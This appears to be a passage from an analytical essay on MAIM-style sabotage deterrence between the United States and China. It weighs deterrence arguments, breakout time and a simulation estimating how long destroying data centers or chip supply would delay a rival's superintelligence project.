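A state may also lack the means to carry out its threat. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He first made this argument with two RAND colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Stopping a few leading projects might be enough and would be easier, but the saboteur would have to know which ones mattered. Mazarr also warns that the threatened state could race to build superintelligence before the attack came, and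 that the superintelligence might then protect it from any attack.

Covert sabotage reduces the risk of retaliation, since the target may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence does not depend on attribution, because a developer can fear sabotage from any source. But a state that wants a particular concession has to communicate its demand, which makes it the obvious suspect. If the sabotage stays hidden, as Stuxnet did at first, the target won't know that anyone wants it to stop its project.

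Delaney estimates that if China expected to be disempowered, there is about a 60 percent chance it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. He considers cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes. He adds that attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

Wildeford and Delaney also write that if the United States refused to accept MAIM, it could promise massive retaliation for sabotage, protect its data centers and make its progress hard to follow. The defender who commented on their article conceded that threatening all-out retaliation was a plausible way out of MAIM, though a destabilizing one. Washington might see little reason to choose anything else if it believed it was winning.

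### What a state gains by stopping

Rehman and colleagues raise a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or suffers successful sabotage. If the two results are equally bad, the state may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

In the strike inequality, this means that the value of abstaining (A) and the extra loss from an attack (R) are both zero. With V = 10, the project is then worth 10(1 − pq) to the state, which is positive unless the state is certain that an attack will come and succeed. Assurance matters at least as much as the threat. Suppose that by stopping the dangerous work, the state could keep its ordinary AI industry and be sure that its rival had stopped too. If that raised A to 4, the state would give up the project once pq passed 0.6.

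Threatening targets outside the project would increase R and could have a similar effect. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, because sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to end it. That would make MAIM deterrence by punishment, with a higher risk of a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods if other states tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. If the rival dismissed every warning and hardened its sites, the other states would at least know its intentions and could consider what to do next. This is a reasonable defense of making threats, but in offering it Hendrycks and Khoja concede that threats may not deter some rivals.

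Any assurance would have to cover the threatening state's own AI work. Delaney points out that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. A joint slowdown would be easier to accept, but each side would need to check that the other had slowed down. A government that stopped one kind of research might also worry that its rival would next demand an end to another.

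The country in the lead could also promise not to use superintelligence against its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from Washington would reassure Russia. Delaney explains that nobody can make a country keep its word once it has a decisive advantage. He suggests that the United States could build the promise into its AI models, so that they would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create a model without that restriction. But Washington might not want to limit its options, and China would need some way to confirm that the restriction worked.

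Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would spread out, hide and protect its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so he sees less danger that one country will suddenly dominate the rest. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient.

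Mazarr's plan and MAIM would work badly together. He advises countries to bury and disperse their data centers, which Hendrycks and Khoja treat as evidence of hostile intentions. If Washington followed one theory and Beijing the other, each might misread the other government's precautions.

### The "Threat of Sabotage" scenario

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider MAIM as one of four possible futures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an internationally agreed halt to the most advanced AI development, and they judge the other futures against that goal. In the MAIM future, which they call "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep their AI at a low level because they expect rivals to interfere if they go further, so a treaty isn't strictly necessary.

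Whether this is stable depends on how much countries can see, how well they can sabotage each other, and how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Barnett and Scher call this last period the breakout time. Let d be the time a rival takes to detect the attempt, a the time it takes to decide and carry out the sabotage, and t the breakout time. The threat can work only if

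d + a < t

If detection takes four months and the response takes one, a breakout time of six months leaves a month to spare. A better algorithm that cut the breakout time to four months would make the threat useless, even if the saboteurs were ready. Inspections would speed up detection, and dismantling data centers or chip factories would lengthen the breakout time. Countries might also have to delete AI systems that could automate research, but Barnett and Scher think this would be difficult to verify.

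Sabotage may become harder to repeat. Each attack shows the victim a weakness it can fix, so rivals could eventually run out of methods. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players representing the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both countries kept developing AI, but more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in a game don't face the pressures of real governments.

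Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high, compared with medium if governments continue to leave AI mostly to private companies. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium instead of high, because development would be slower. But even if the threat prevented war, countries could still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Barnett and Scher would therefore use the scenario mainly as a step toward an agreed halt.

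Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. This is the product of the 70 and 60 percent already mentioned and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down if China resorted to sabotage. All three figures are one researcher's judgments, and lowering each by 10 points would reduce the result to 15 percent.

### Governments in late 2026

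There is no public sign that any government has adopted MAIM as policy, though officials could be planning sabotage in secret. Early in 2026, Mazarr wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in such terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

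Researchers close to the American government have begun to study attacks on AI resources more generally. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how countries might build up their own supplies of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers while trying to reduce a rival's. It mentions Iran's drone attacks on data centers as an example of direct action. Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, but their model is an early research tool and does not set out American policy.

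The most relevant official step so far is an agreement to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. In a statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

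The announcement included no red line for AI research and no threat to sabotage anyone who crossed it, but the channel could reduce the risk of false alarms. If a large training run failed for no obvious reason, the American government could ask the Chinese government about it before deciding that China was responsible. China would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty, so the American government would still need its own evidence.

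## How long destroying computing sites would delay a rival

Delaney counts sabotage as a success if it delays American AI development by at least six months. Whether destroying data centers could cause that long a delay depends on how quickly their owner can replace the lost compute. Repair crews at Leuna in 1944 were trying to restore earlier output. An AI developer also has new sites under construction and new chips on order, which may soon provide more compute than it lost.

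### Replacing a stock that is still growing

Suppose a country's stock of compute triples every year, and an attacker destroys 90 percent of it in a day. The attacker leaves the chip factories and building sites alone, so new compute arrives on the old schedule. Call the original stock 1. Without the attack, the country would have had 3ᵗ after t years. With it, the country has

3ᵗ − 0.9

This equals 1, the old level, after ln(1.9)/ln(3) ≈ 0.58 years, or about seven months, but the country is still behind its original plan. After two years it has 8.1 instead of 9, which puts it about five weeks behind. The lag shrinks because the loss is fixed while the total keeps growing.

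The result is very different if regrowth is proportional to what survives, for instance because the owner buys new chips with revenue from the surviving ones. The stock is then 0.1 × 3ᵗ. It returns to its old level after ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years, and the country stays 2.1 years behind its plan for as long as the growth continues.

The tripling is only an assumption. The 2025 forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* assumes that world compute production grows 2.25 times a year and the share going to AI grows 1.5 times, which together give growth of about 3.4 times a year. At that rate, the country's stock returns to its old level in a little over six months, and after two years the country is three or four weeks behind. These rates are also assumptions, not measurements. If growth is much slower and the stock only doubles each year, recovery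 takes 11 months, and after two years the country is still more than four months behind.

Growth in compute could slow because chipmakers cannot keep up. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, companies planning to expand their compute consistently name chip manufacturing as the bottleneck. An executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, said that TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that companies were held back by the supply of wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes chips, rather than by electricity.

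### Why production matters more than stock

If a country's compute triples every year, eight ninths of what it will have in two years does not exist yet. Destroying only its existing chips would not affect that part. The table shows the effect of instead cutting new supply to a tenth of the planned level, and of doing both.

| What the country loses | Compute after two years (today = 1) | Lag behind the plan |
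|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | None |
| 90 percent of existing compute | 8.1 | 5 weeks |
| 90 percent of new supply | 1.8 | About 18 months |
| 90 percent of both | 0.9 | About 25 months |

The last row gives the same 2.1 years as proportional regrowth, because in both cases the country always has a tenth of what it had planned.

Holding new supply down for two years would be difficult, because an attacker would have to bomb or blockade Taiwan.

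### A simulation of attacks on compute

A simulation from 2026 replaces these fixed rates with forecasts. Its target is the effective compute needed to train either an AI that outperforms human AI researchers or a superintelligence. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new algorithm halves the calculations needed for a given level of performance, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

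The simulation uses a forecast of hardware growth by Romeo Dean, an AI forecaster. Its estimates of how each country's compute is divided among sites are based on data on large clusters collected by Epoch AI, a research organization. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, but its share falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack because the United States is assumed to restrict imports, smuggling and remote access. For software, the simulation uses a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more compute allows more experiments and so produces better algorithms. The simulation then removes some of a country's hardware and measures how much later that country reaches the target.

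In the minimal scenarios, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply. Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of existing compute barely changes when the country reaches the target, for the arithmetic reason given above. Attacking the chip supply causes a peak delay almost ten times as long.

In the medium scenario, the country loses both its data centers and its supply of new chips. This does not increase the longest possible delay much, but it makes an attack late in the project more effective. A country that has just lost its data centers depends more on new chips, so losing those as well does more harm.

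In the maximal scenario, the attacker also keeps destroying 90 percent of the new compute that comes into use each month. If the damaged factories deliver a tenth of the planned chips and the attacker destroys nine tenths of those, only 1 percent of the planned supply survives. In the simple example, the rival would regain its old level of compute after ln(91)/ln(3), or about 4.1 years.

The author estimates an overall delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is no more than three years in any scenario. These results support MIRI's earlier doubts that sabotage could deny a state advanced AI, since a state willing to keep going would eventually develop it.

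The attacks would also be very large. Companies have been putting most of their chips into a small number of increasingly large sites, and Delaney too describes compute as highly centralized. If this continues, a few dozen sites will hold most of a country's AI compute. Even with this concentration, the simulation's author thinks an attack on compute and its supply chain would involve several dozen targets, and calls this count conservative. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of targets without nuclear weapons. Several dozen is fewer than that, but far more than the single reactor Israel destroyed in each of its raids on Iraq and Syria.

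The concentration might not last either, since a developer that expected an attack could spread its chips over more sites.

### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

A government could respond to an attack by taking over the surviving compute and giving it to the country's leading AI laboratory. In the simulation, the laboratory receives 90 percent of the surviving chips and of all new ones, and uses them entirely for research. This reallocation nearly cancels the delay in the medium scenario.

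The effect is so large because a laboratory normally has only part of the country's compute and uses much of that to serve customers. Suppose it has a quarter of the national total. In the simulation, 37 percent of the leading laboratory's compute initially goes to customers, which leaves about 16 percent of the national total for its research. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's compute, and the laboratory gets nine tenths of the rest and uses it all for research, its research compute falls to 9 percent of the old total, a loss of less than half.

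With these numbers, any attack that destroys less than about 82 percent would leave the laboratory with more research compute than before. The author finds that attacks on the chip supply alone could have a similar effect. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, the blockade might frighten the US government into pooling the country's chips, and the leading American laboratory could end up with more compute than before.

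This is probably too favorable to the defender. If the attacker had hit the largest sites first, the surviving chips would be scattered among smaller ones. Researchers could use them for many separate experiments, but the largest training runs work best with all the chips in one place. Banks, hospitals and other businesses would also lose computing they relied on, and the government would need the legal power to take it from them. Some of these objections would matter less in a war.

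### Attacking early or late

In the simulation, attacks on the chip supply cause the most delay early in a project. Later, the developer has already installed most of the chips it needs, so only an attack on its data centers can cause an immediate delay.

The simple example shows the same pattern. Suppose a project needs nine times today's compute, the country would reach that level in two years if not attacked, and software does not improve. The table compares two attacks. One cuts new supply to a tenth of the planned amount until the project has the compute it needs. The other destroys 90 percent of the compute installed at the time of the attack.

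| When the attack comes | Delay from cutting new supply | Delay from destroying installed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before completion | 24 months | 1 month |
| One year before | 21 months | 3 months |
| Three months before | 13 months | 6 months |
| Just before completion | None | 7 months |

Two years before the project was complete, a government would have little evidence that it was dangerous. The government would see companies buying chips and constructing buildings, much as they had the year before, and experts would disagree about what the finished system could do. It would be hard to persuade a cabinet to start a war on that evidence.

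Suppose the government puts the chance that the project is dangerous at 10 percent two years ahead and at 70 percent three months ahead. Cutting the supply at two years would delay a dangerous project by an expected 2.4 months (10 percent of 24 months). Waiting until three months ahead would raise this to about 9 months (70 percent of 13 months), so on these numbers it is better to wait, because the estimated chance of danger rises faster than the delay shrinks.

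The delay from cutting supply falls from 13 months to nothing over the last three months before completion, and nobody can forecast completion that precisely. If a government planned to act three months ahead but completion came three months earlier than expected, the chips would already be installed. The government would then have to attack data centers on its rival's own territory, which is more likely to start a nuclear war.

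A government may also change its mind suddenly. Lawfare notes that it is hard to judge from outside how soon Chinese leaders expect human-level AI. They may not expect it soon, but faster progress in American laboratories, continued export controls and harsher language from Washington could all make them reconsider. By then, an attack on supply might cause a shorter delay than it would have earlier.

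### Why the options are unequal

The United States has much more compute than China, so China would have to destroy more of it, and China's armed forces are less able than America's to reach targets overseas. Even a successful attack might gain China very little. For example, if the United States had 75 units of compute and China had 9, with both stocks tripling each year, destroying 90 percent of the American stock would leave the United States with 7.5 units, slightly fewer than China. The United States would regain the lead in about a week if its new supply continued.

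China could also attack the chip supply, but that would damage its own supply. It relies on Nvidia chips, imported legally or smuggled, and most of them are made from TSMC wafers. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Huawei's chips are almost as good as Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, but they also need advanced wafers from TSMC. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is trying to make such wafers, but the project did not expect it to succeed in time to matter by 2027.

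In the same example, suppose the attack cuts American supply to a tenth of the plan and Chinese supply to half. The American stock starts at 7.5 and still triples each year, because production and stock have fallen in the same proportion. China starts at 9 but adds chips at only half the planned rate. The United States is ahead again after a little over four months, even if it does not retaliate. If it destroys Chinese data centers in return, China ends up further behind than it was before the attack.

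A country's total compute only partly determines what its best laboratory can do, however, because the country can put more of its chips into a few projects. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* concludes that China, despite its much smaller total, has enough GPUs to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, and possibly to keep up as American clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000. If current trends continue, though, a leading model will need millions of GPUs by 2030, and China's smaller supply will matter more.

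Washington has less need than Beijing to bomb computing sites because it can already slow Chinese AI by restricting chip exports. This is much safer than an attack, though smuggling weakens the restrictions. If Washington did attack, it would have fewer sites to destroy than Beijing would, but it would still risk nuclear retaliation.

Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. A nuclear power with few AI data centers would lose little compute if its victim attacked them in return. Such a country might threaten American and Chinese projects to get a place in negotiations over AI, although it would still risk retaliation against its other assets.

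### Investors and power equipment

In the simulation, the country under attack spends whatever it takes to keep to its original construction schedule. Private investors, however, might be unwilling to pay for a billion-dollar building that a missile may hit. The attacks on Amazon in the Gulf led some insurers to refuse certain risks.

If a country loses 90 percent of its compute and fear of further attacks halves new supply, recovery to the old level takes 11 months instead of 7. More importantly, the country is almost nine months behind its plan after two years, compared with five weeks if investment continues. Nearly all of this delay comes from investors' reaction, so a government might best limit the damage by insuring or financing new data centers itself. The US government would probably do so if it saw AI as vital to its security, but organizing the money would take time.

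The owner of a destroyed data center would also have trouble replacing its power equipment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* puts the wait for a new transformer at more than four years in one passage and more than two in another. The estimates draw on sources from 2023 and 2024 and probably cover different sizes of transformer. With either wait, rebuilding would take much longer than the seven months in the first example.

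A data center drawing 100 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized American city, needs around 2,700 tons of copper and 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel. At that ratio, replacing one gigawatt would take around 27,000 tons of copper and 1,500 to 2,000 tons of transformer steel. The institute says China makes more than 70 percent of the world's transformer steel, so China could slow an American recovery by refusing to sell it.

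But these waits might not slow the recovery. In the first calculation, the owner never rebuilds the destroyed sites, and the new compute goes into buildings that were already planned. The recovery slows only if the attack also affects those buildings, for instance by damaging the grid they need or diverting transformers to repairs elsewhere, so that new chips have to wait in warehouses.

If an attack spared a site's grid connection, the owner might prefer to rebuild there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that obtaining power and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, although the country is among the world's fastest at providing them. An owner with a working connection and the necessary permits could avoid much of that wait.

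### The forecast of software progress

Software may matter more to the result than any of these physical limits. Suppose an attack leaves a project with a tenth of the compute it needs and no prospect of more chips. It can still finish once its algorithms are ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor a each year, the wait is

ln(10)/ln(a)

The wait is one year at a = 10, 2.1 years at a = 3, and 5.7 years at a = 1.5. Changing a alone covers the simulation's whole range of one to five years.

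The faster rates depend on AI systems doing a growing share of the research, in which case even a badly damaged laboratory could progress quickly. But researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, so an attack should slow improvements in software too. The simulation includes this effect, but nobody has seen how a leading laboratory works after losing nine tenths of its chips. Its researchers might waste less compute and find better methods, as DeepSeek did with fewer chips than its American competitors, or they might be unable to test their most important ideas.

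The simulation's author also assumes that a more efficient algorithm helps equally at every scale. If some improvements work only in very large training runs, a country limited to small clusters would benefit less from them, and the delay would be longer.

### What the attack leaves intact

Destroying a data center does not necessarily destroy the AI model its owner trained there. The owner can copy the model's weights, as Wildeford and Delaney worry China could, and keep the copy somewhere safe. Some Amazon customers permanently lost data that they had stored only in Bahrain, but a leading laboratory is unlikely to store its best model in only one place.

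An attack is most effective before a model's training is finished. Afterwards, the laboratory could still run the model on its remaining chips, though in fewer copies. That reduction would matter if the danger comes from thousands of AI systems doing research together, but much less if a few copies could design a new weapon.

China might also steal the weights before attacking American data centers. It would then have the same model as the United States, but Delaney doubts this would make China competitive, because it would have less compute to run the model on.

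The simulation does not cover the loss of skilled people. Most AI researchers do not work inside data centers, so they would probably survive an attack on them and could keep working elsewhere. Chip factories depend more on the engineers who work in them, and losing those engineers could keep delaying new chips long after the equipment was replaced. Electricians and construction crews would also be scarce if several dozen sites needed repairs at once.

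A state might delay a rival without destroying its hardware or model weights. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. American officials might then not trust their own models with military work until someone had checked them. The delay would last as long as the checks took.

All these estimates also assume that the defender keeps racing. It could instead decide that the project was not worth a war and negotiate, and the delay might then be much longer than five years. The simulation's author thinks the defender would more likely move its research into hardened sites under military control and give priority to AI that could defeat the attacker. The attacker would then have gained a few years, but any safety research the defender did in that time would have to compete with its work on weapons.
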